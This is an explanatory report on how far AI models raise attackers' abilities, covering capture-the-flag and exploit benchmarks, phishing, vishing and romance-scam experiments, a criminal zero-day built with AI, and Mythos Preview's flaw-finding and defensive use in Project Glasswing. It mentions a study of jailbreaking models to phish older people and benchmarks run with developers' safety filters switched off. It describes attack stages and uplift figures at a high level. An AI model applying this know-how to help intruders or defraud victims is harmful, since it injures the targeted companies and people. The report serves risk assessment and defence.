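The first model tested on the 50 challenges was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, working as an agent that could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but could not give them breakthrough abilities.

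The model solved 40 percent of the tasks in operational security, 30 percent in malware development, 11 percent in information gathering and 6.25 percent in exploiting flaws. These rates would fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 tasks, or 11 of 50 in total. If those were the counts, solving one more exploitation task would have doubled the score in that area, so the differences between the weaker areas mean little.

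The model scored high on operational security, the skill of staying hidden, which most earlier tests of AI hacking had neglected. The researchers suspect that these tasks were easier because they required fewer long sequences of perfectly written commands, so the score may reflect the form of the tasks more than an ability to stay hidden. Measuring how agents fare against working host defences requires a test such as AgentCyberRange.

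Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed because of small errors, such as using the wrong option for a command or inventing one that didn't exist, and these added up in tasks with many steps. It also had trouble with strategy, trying generic approaches that didn't suit the problem or repeating a failed approach with minor changes. The medium and hard challenges required the judgement to notice that an approach was wrong and look for another, as an experienced intruder would have done.

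Later models have beaten these scores. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025. Part of the improvement may come from more generous rules, since Google gave the newer models 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. But the Gemini 2.5 models still failed half of the hard challenges, so Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better at hacking. Models have since improved at exploitation, once their weakest area, and have helped attackers build a zero-day exploit.

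Google had also commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack. An agent might have to explore a network, exploit a flaw, look around from its new position and exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, although it could do almost all the hard tasks separately. Partly for this reason, Google judged that the model had not reached the level at which it would add severe harm.

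That limit was temporary too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates from cyber range results that a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview has a 60 percent chance of completing a full attack chain. Irregular, which supplied the original 50 challenges, reports in *FrontierCyber* that models are reaching the top of many established tests. Its new benchmark uses real systems with their normal defences and no planted flaws, and it gives the model no hint about where to look.

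### A worked example

The same amount of help can matter a lot at one stage of an attack and hardly at all at another, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the group attacking Marlow Pumps has to get through five stages and has the following chances of succeeding at each stage it reaches.

| Stage | Chance of success | Chance for the whole attack if this stage never failed |
|---|---|---|
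| Research the company | 0.9 | 10.8% |
| Get the clerk to open an attachment | 0.9 | 10.8% |
| Run a program on her computer without EDR blocking it | 0.3 | 32.4% |
| Reach the file servers | 0.5 | 19.4% |
| Copy the files out and collect the money | 0.8 | 12.2% |

The attack works only if every stage works, so the chances multiply:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.0972

The group succeeds 9.7 percent of the time. A model that made its research perfect would raise this only to 10.8 percent. A model that raised the chance of success at the third stage from 0.3 to 0.9 would triple the overall chance to 29.2 percent. The fourth stage would then be the weakest, and perfecting it as well would raise the overall chance to 58.3 percent.

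Even if each attack has only a 9.7 percent chance of success, a group that attacks 1,000 similar companies can expect about 97 successes. This is why throughput uplift can be dangerous even when a model adds no new skill. If an attempt costs $2,000, each success costs the group about $20,600. Tripling the chance of success or cutting the cost of an attempt by two thirds brings that down to about $6,900.

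### Where the multiplication breaks down

The stages of a real attack affect one another. Good research makes the message to the clerk more convincing, so a model that improves the first stage may also improve the second. Some victims are also more careful than others. Suppose the group's chances at the third and fourth stages are 0.55 and 0.9 against the careless half of the 1,000 companies, and 0.05 and 0.1 against the careful half. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.5, but the group now succeeds 16.2 percent of the time, because a company that is weak at one stage tends to be weak at the next. Multiplying the averages would predict 97 victims instead of 162.

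Dependence can also hurt the attacker. If security software makers learn to recognise the group's program, the third stage becomes harder at every company that uses their products.

Attackers also retry. With three independent attempts at the third stage, the group's chance of at least one success there rises from 30 to 66 percent, and its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 9.7 to 21.3 percent. That is more than half the benefit of the much better model, without any new skill. In practice, a failed attempt may put Marlow's IT department on guard, so later attempts will probably be less likely to succeed. Capture-the-flag challenges usually have no such penalty, so a model that needs 200 attempts to solve one might be useless against a company that notices the first attempt.

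Whether a stage is a bottleneck also depends on which routes the attacker has. Suppose the group can pay an initial access broker for a way into Marlow's network, and that this works 60 percent of the time and replaces the second and third stages. The whole attack then succeeds 21.6 percent of the time without AI. The better model still brings the rate to 29.2 percent, but the uplift is now under 8 percentage points, compared with over 19 without the broker.

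The table has no row for planning. An agent that recognises when an approach won't work and switches to another improves the whole attack, even if it is no better at any single stage. This kind of judgement is easy to miss when skills are tested separately.

Researchers have run into this problem with real estimates. The cyber range results put one kind of attack at 60 percent, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also contains a figure of 8.4 percent for the same kind of attack, calculated by multiplying the estimated chances for its separate phases. The discrepancy is unexplained, though retries and connections between stages could account for some of it, and the estimates for the phases may have been too low. A developer who relied on the multiplied figure would have considered the model much safer than a developer who watched it work through a network.

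Better estimates for the phases might narrow the gap. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes nine models of AI-assisted attacks, with numbers from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Such studies are slow, so the project also tried using language models to simulate the experts. This would make the numbers easier to update as AI improves, if the simulated experts forecast well enough.

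There is still no agreed way to choose between these methods. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, states that no framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities is widely accepted, and that these capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. The consultation offers expert judgement, not formal findings, but developers' own practice supports it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each of its member companies has published its own framework for dangerous capabilities, and setting thresholds for cyber risks remains difficult. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to establish their own classified benchmarks.

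Although the measurements are poor, the National Academies consultation predicts that attackers will benefit more than defenders in the near term. AI can speed up research, deception and the search for flaws, and an attacker can use the results immediately. A defender who learns of a flaw just as quickly still has to coordinate the repair across several teams and make sure that it doesn't break anything.

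## Phishing: experiments comparing AI-written and human-written messages

Deception is one of the easier attack skills to measure, because researchers can send people AI-written and human-written messages and count how many fall for each. Most of these experiments test phishing.

Writing the message is only one part of phishing. The group attacking Marlow Pumps also has to choose the accounts clerk as a target, research her, and keep up the conversation if she answers. To reach her inbox, it needs a believable sender address and a way past the mail filter. It then has to use whatever she gives away, for example by logging in with her password before she changes it.

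Writing and conversation are language skills. They include cultural knowledge, such as how formally a supplier would address a clerk. Choosing and researching a victim are partly language skills too, since much of the work is reading and summarising web pages. Delivering the message and using the stolen access are technical tasks.

### An experiment with 101 people

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) made an early and careful comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, but didn't mention phishing or say that they would record clicks. They then randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

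The control group received an ordinary spam message, and 12 percent clicked the link. Human experts wrote the second group's email, following established advice on persuasion, and 54 percent clicked. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile, and wrote and sent a personalized email without human help. Again, 54 percent clicked. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct the profile or the text, and 56 percent clicked.

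With 25 people in a group, chance can move a result by about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment can't show that AI and experts were equally good. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas the AI wrote one for each person. The 12 percent depends on one spam message, which the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it.

The time savings are clearer. Researching one person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while checking and correcting the AI's work took under 3 minutes. The fully automatic version cost about four cents per email. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent.

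Models had improved quickly to reach this level. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported that 30 to 44 percent of recipients clicked on emails that GPT-4 wrote alone, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails that people wrote with an expert method. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Hoxhunt found AI 31 percent less effective than its human experts in 2023 and 24 percent more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells anti-phishing training, so it benefits if the threat looks serious.

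### A test on a whole university

Human experts clearly outperformed AI in a much larger experiment. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of its regular security training. Given only an email address, their program ran a web search, and small open-weight models turned the first five results into a profile, picked a plausible false sender and wrote the message. For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 personal emails, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each one. The remaining employees received one of two generic emails.

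| Type of email | 2024 experiment | Braunschweig test |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Expert-written | 54% (one text for the group) | 24.2% (one text per person) |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, corrected by a person | 56% | Not tested |

The two columns come from very different situations. The 2024 recruits were expecting marketing emails, while the university had warned its staff about a phishing exercise a week before it began, so only the differences within each column provide much evidence about AI.

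In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, personalisation by AI appears to have raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2, less than the near tripling they report. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the search had found no public information, and these people clicked less often. The lower estimate is based only on employees with public information, of whom about 7 percent clicked on the generic AI-written email and 5 percent on the human-written one.

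More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. About 12 percent of employees clicked when the AI worked from a short or medium profile of them, but about half that rate clicked when it worked from the longest profiles. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the details that would have made the message seem personal. People with a large public presence may also be more careful.

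The human lead may not last. The largest model in the program had 14 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side trial. Better models could even exceed the human result, since it took only seven minutes of a researcher's time, although Czybik and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

### Conversations, phone calls and older people

A suspicious recipient may write back, and the attacker then needs to keep up a conversation. The longest test of this skill studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone over weeks before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 volunteers chat with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked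 the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten people (46 percent) did so for the AI and four (18 percent) for the human.

The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so they were probably less persuasive than professional fraudsters. They also recommended a different app, a puzzle game instead of a productivity tool, which may explain part of the gap. But the volunteers reported more trust in the AI, and several praised it as a good listener.

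In voice phishing, or vishing, the attacker must also respond immediately. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that telephoned 240 paid participants, who played employees of an invented company and had invented secrets to protect. The system got secrets from 52 percent of participants overall, 77 percent of those who had received no warning and 33 percent of those who had received the strongest warning. The participants had nothing to lose by revealing the secrets, and the experiment had no human callers for comparison.

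A newer study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), included human voices. The researchers gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. In total, 16.5 percent said they would or might. The figure rose to 36 percent for a call that used a cloned voice to impersonate a sister in distress. Participants rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones. These percentages don't predict real losses, because participants only said whether they would comply and didn't have to hand over money.

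The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, identifies cheap automation as the main risk. It estimates that a fraudster paying American wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice models would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Even the most profitable of the three would need 226 days of continuous calling to repay the cost of building the system. Gangs don't have to pay American wages, and Black Basta evidently found human callers worth their cost, so AI's advantage over existing gangs is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

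In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025), with help from Reuters journalists, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11 percent) clicked. The experiment shows that AI-written emails can deceive older people, but not whether they work better than human-written ones, because it didn't test any. Human-run scams already work on this group. Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?* describes an experiment in which researchers posed as a government agency and contacted 644 people with an average age of 85.6, and 16.4 percent fell for it completely.

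### What open persuasion says about deception

AI models can also change people's minds in open argument, where their performance against the best humans is better understood than in phishing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI model or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics and prepare in advance. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

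In another experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The models' advantage probably came from writing more text and writing it faster, which limits what it means for phishing. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and the unrestricted AI made about 37. A phishing email has no room for that many, and its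 recipient hasn't agreed to a conversation, whereas these participants were paid and typically talked for 14 minutes.

The clerk at Marlow has to decide whether a phishing message really comes from her supplier, so a plausible situation may matter more than a good argument. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier field experiments, including one with 7,225 students in which 37.3 percent clicked on a warning about their course registration. The average click rate across all the emails was 13.3 percent.

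Other findings apply more directly to deception. Participants in Hackenburg's study mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both persuaded them about equally. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid humans at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers, but its effect weakened over repeated interactions. The persuasion in Hackenburg's study also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but someone stealing a password only needs the victim to believe them for a few minutes. The persuasion results are most relevant to frauds that depend on long text conversations.

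### From a click to a foothold

Researchers can't phish strangers without warning, so some measure opinions instead of behaviour. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated how suspicious emails looked, because testing the emails on their intended targets would have raised ethical problems. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) chose what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Most experiments that count clicks use volunteers, who know they are in some kind of study. The Braunschweig staff did not consent individually, because the training was mandatory, but they received a warning.

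The Braunschweig experiment also differed from a real attack because the researchers had the university's mail filter let their emails through. When they tested the emails against the filter separately, it flagged only 1 of 3,949, so the wording contained little that it could detect. But real campaigns often reuse sender names and web addresses, which defenders can block once they notice them.

AI models may also improve phishing filters. In the 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails. Companies would not tolerate a filter that wrongly stopped one legitimate email in ten, yet such a filter would still have a 15 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 18 emails.

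A click alone usually gives the attacker nothing. The recipient still has to type a password into a false page or run a file, and the attacker then has to get past the company's defences to use the result. Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a hardware security key, works only at the genuine website's address, so an imitation page gets nothing it can use. It helps less if a caller talks an employee into approving access. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) describes a 2025 campaign in which callers persuaded employees to give up credentials and authorise software that the attackers controlled. Dozens of organisations fell victim to such calls that year.

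How much a higher click rate helps the group depends on how often a click leads to usable access. If the group emails all 400 people at Marlow, a click rate of 4 percent yields about 16 clicks and a rate of 10 percent about 40. If every click gave access, the better emails would add almost nothing, because the group needs only one click. If one click in twenty gave access, the chance of getting in at least once would be 55 percent with the worse emails and 87 percent with the better ones, assuming that nobody raises the alarm. With good login protection, the share of clicks that give access could be far lower, and no experiment described here measured that share.

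### Who was short of writing skill

Criminals who write in their own language and send everyone the same message have never had trouble getting text, because they can copy a message that has worked before. In the Braunschweig experiment, the generic AI-written email did no better than an old template from the university's own training.

Attackers writing in a foreign language did have a skill gap. Conti advertised for people who could write well to Americans, and romance-baiting gangs have used models to meet the same need. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, to sound like the wealthy person they were impersonating, and to draft replies. Before that, scripts had made up for some of the workers' lack of social skill. The click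 experiments probably understate how much these attackers gain, because they compare AI with capable human writers. A fair test would compare these attackers' messages written with and without a model.

Attackers who want thousands of tailored messages have been limited more by time than by skill. The Braunschweig program generated 4,010 personalised emails in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, at a cost of roughly $120. Producing them by hand at 34 minutes each would have taken one person about 2,270 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The uplift is mainly in throughput, and it is large even though the emails were worse than an expert's. An expert who wants to deceive one particular person gains much less.

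Cheap AI-written text does not automatically lead scam operations to replace low-cost workers, either. In one romance-baiting operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff did the scripted work of finding victims and gaining their trust. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model, even though this work seems well suited to automation. They also said that senior staff took over when it was time to get the victim's money, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work.

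## Finding and exploiting software flaws: a zero-day built with AI

The group attacking Marlow Pumps can get in through a software flaw even if no employee makes the kind of mistake that phishing relies on. This route takes three skills: finding a flaw, building a reliable exploit for it, and using the exploit in a live operation.

Someone looking for flaws reads a program's code or runs a fuzzer, a tool that feeds the program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. To build an exploit, an attacker usually has to turn a crash into control of the machine, which requires understanding precisely how the program arranges its data in memory while it runs. Operating systems and browsers have layers of defence against this, so one exploit may have to combine several flaws. The exploit should also work the first time. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues note in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop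 exploits* (2026) that an attacker may get only one attempt, which makes reliability important in the exploits that people buy and sell.

In a live operation, the attacker has to find machines with the flaw, deliver the exploit and stay unnoticed. These steps take time and money, but according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), building the exploit was the step most held up by a shortage of experts. In Google DeepMind's survey, preparing the exploit and the malware cost an average of five months of an expert's pay. A gang without such an expert had to buy an exploit or wait for someone to publish one.

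### The exploit Google found

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. Several prominent criminals had planned a mass attack together. Their exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It worked against a popular open-source tool for managing systems through a web browser.

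Google has high confidence that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and build the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was Gemini. The script had many tutorial-style explanatory comments, detailed help menus and textbook formatting, all typical of the material language models are trained on. It also included an invented severity score for the flaw. Official scores normally appear when someone publishes a flaw, and nobody had published this one.

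These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google adds that models are good at finding this kind of flaw. The tool's developer had written an assumption into the code that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Such a contradiction doesn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer would probably miss it, but a model can work out what the developer intended and notice that the code does something else. A model could therefore plausibly have found the flaw, although people find such errors too.

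The exploit bypassed only the second login check. The criminals still needed a valid user name and password for each system, so a mass attack would have required a large supply of stolen credentials. If Marlow had used the tool, the criminals would first have had to trick an administrator into revealing a password or buy one from someone who had done so.

The attack seems to have failed at the third skill. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with their use of the exploit. The article doesn't describe the errors, so either the model or the criminals may have made them, but the criminals apparently didn't catch them. Google also told the tool's developer about the flaw, and thinks finding it early may have prevented the attack. The developer has since released a fix.

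The case doesn't show how much the model helped the criminals, since they were not beginners and might have managed without it. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks there are probably many more AI-built zero-days than Google can trace. He may well be right, because Google recognised this one by its style and could miss others that lack it, but their number is hard to estimate.

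State hackers use models for the same kind of work. Google observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for those flaws. Google considers the resulting collection of exploits impractical to manage without AI. The group already had experts, so AI mostly increases how much work it can do.

### Mythos Preview and the jump in exploit building

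AI developers can test these skills more systematically. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the model on real software. They gave it a program and its source code on an isolated machine, with a short request to find a security flaw. Different copies searched different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

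The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

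Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and built a working exploit for it in several hours, with no human help after the first request. The exploit gives anyone on the internet complete control of an affected server. An outside company had got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

The biggest change was in exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding them, and all 112 that Anthropic sent to the developers of the Firefox browser were real. But when Anthropic asked it to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

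This difference helps to explain a public disagreement about the model in which both sides can be right. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The research organisation Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a big jump in AI's ability to exploit them.

Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans, it couldn't exploit any of them because of the system's layered defences. When it started with an ordinary user's access, it combined two to four flaws to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases.

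Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. This is direct evidence that the model can supply skills its users lack, but the report omits the number of failed attempts, and engineers at an AI company are unusually good at using models.

### What help the benchmarks allow

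Exploit benchmarks use known flaws, so researchers can run the same test on many models. The largest, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), has 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser) and in the core of Linux. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has two hours to build an exploit that recovers a hidden string. In the main test, the standard defences were off. A second model then checked that the exploit used the intended flaw.

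Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17 percent), GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Opus 4.6 solved 15. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and repeated the solved tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21. The defences stopped most of the exploits, though attackers with many targets can tolerate a high failure rate.

The scores may understate what the models can do. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and each model had only one attempt. Wang and colleagues also didn't count it as a success when a model recovered the hidden string through a flaw other than the intended one, though that would satisfy an attacker. Mythos Preview did this in another 69 tasks and GPT-5.5 in another 90.

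Another benchmark, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 fixed flaws in V8 along with the fixes. It leaves on V8's sandbox, which is meant to confine an attack to part of the engine. SCONE-bench uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain, and requires the model to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Cheng and colleagues report Mythos Preview's results on both benchmarks.

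| Test | Help for the model | Limits | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, defences off | Source code, description and triggering input | Two hours, one attempt | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitGym, defences on | The same | Only tasks it had solved without them | 45 of 157 |
| ExploitBench | Flawed version of V8 and the fix | 300 turns, six attempts | 21 of 41 |
| SCONE-bench | The contract to attack | Eight attempts | 12 of 12 |

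On ExploitBench, only one model besides Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine, and it did so for two flaws with the help of a company's private software. For one flaw, Mythos Preview built an almost perfectly reliable exploit, whereas the publicly known exploits had depended on chance. A developer of the benchmark and another expert had once discussed the approach it used but dismissed it as too complicated.

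The model could steal money directly from the contracts in SCONE-bench, and the simulated thefts totaled $35 million. A thief who attacks a smart contract can skip phishing, lateral movement and negotiation, but still has to launder the money. None of these benchmarks measure what an attacker does inside a company's network after the exploit works. Cyber ranges are designed to measure that.

Later models have improved further, though not always by much. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Mythos 5.1 as at least equal to Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. OpenAI made a larger advance. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reported in November that the model scored 48.5 percent, six months after GPT-5.5 had solved 13 percent. The two scores are directly comparable only if OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber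 with the same time limit and also left the defences off.

The researchers switched off the developers' safeguards for the main ExploitGym test. When they restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88 percent of cases the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved users. These scores are therefore higher than a criminal can normally get with an ordinary account.

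### Cheap expertise, or a skill that few attackers needed

Xiao and colleagues conclude that building exploits now takes only a few thousand dollars and access to a model, not specialised expertise. In one of their tests, Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, which is what the Google experts in DeepMind's survey earn in one working day. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

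The price doesn't include the test system, which specialists built. It ran the model's code on a Windows machine, reported crashes and checked whether each exploit worked. A beginner would need to build or obtain something similar. The eight exploits give full control only to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, so the group attacking Marlow could use them after the clerk opened the attachment, but not to get in.

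Access to capable models is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. It used Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

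Sceptics can reply that most break-ins don't need a zero-day. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet patched. Other intruders don't exploit a software flaw, such as those who got into firewalls through weak passwords in one 2026 campaign. Rob Joyce made a similar point about state hackers.

That is a strong argument against treating zero-days as the main danger, but it applies much less to exploits for known flaws, because AI can build those too.

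### From a published fix to a working exploit

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Security specialists call a flaw at this stage an N-day. Attackers can still use it against any machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

Attackers used to need time for the comparison. In 2017, the WannaCry malware struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, appeared about two weeks after the fix. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

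They then measured how long a model takes to turn a fix into a working exploit. They gave Mythos Preview the changed code for 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, along with the versions before and after each fix, but no descriptions of the flaws. It produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes typically became public 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. The exploits worked against a stand-alone version of the engine, so an attacker would need to do more work to take over a whole computer.

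Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The model received the old and new versions of the program files, a comparison of the two, a partial reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's public notice. It produced 18 crashes from 21 fixes within six hours, and eventually the eight complete exploits. The slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios. By comparison, Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 percent of an organisation's computers, and forces a restart only on day 11.

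The results also cast doubt on how companies decide which fixes can wait. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely".

Faster exploit development adds the most exposure for companies that do install fixes, but slowly. Suppose attackers need 28 days to build an exploit after a fix appears, and Marlow installs fixes after 30 days. Marlow is exposed for 2 days. If attackers need only 1 day, it is exposed for 29. A company that installs fixes after 14 days goes from no exposure to 13 days. A company that never installs them was already an easy target, so faster exploits change little for it.

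These tests measure how quickly a model can build an exploit, not how soon criminals use one. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. They expected major changes within months. The statement gives no measurements, so it is better evidence of official opinion than of actual attacks.

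The agencies' advice is partly in line with the sceptics' view. They tell organisations to patch faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from the internet, replace unsupported software, strengthen logins and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledge that none of this is new. Most of it also protects against attackers who use old flaws or stolen passwords.

### What defenders gain

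A defender can use the same skill to find a flaw before an attacker does. Anthropic started Project Glasswing for this purpose on the day it announced Mythos Preview. It gave the model to major technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

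By 22 May, the project's participants had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the limit on progress was now how fast people could verify, report and fix them. About 150 more organisations joined in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws.

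The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of the 37,966 findings, the list marked only 217 as fixed, and 1,654 were duplicates. The developers of curl, a common program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially registered flaws credited to Anthropic.

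Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts some of this criticism but points out that the list covers only Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. The figure of 217 is therefore a poor estimate of the project's total fixes, though it suggests that many volunteer maintainers have a long backlog.

Models can shorten that queue by also writing the fixes. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system that confirmed 948 Linux flaws and generated a fix for each, for a total of $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per flaw. Maintainers still have to check and accept the fixes, and companies have to install them.

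Building an exploit can also show defenders which flaws matter. The working exploit proved that a standard defence didn't block every attack on the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, though Carlini and colleagues might have assumed from the code that it would. They expect models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers eventually did, but think attackers could have the advantage at first.

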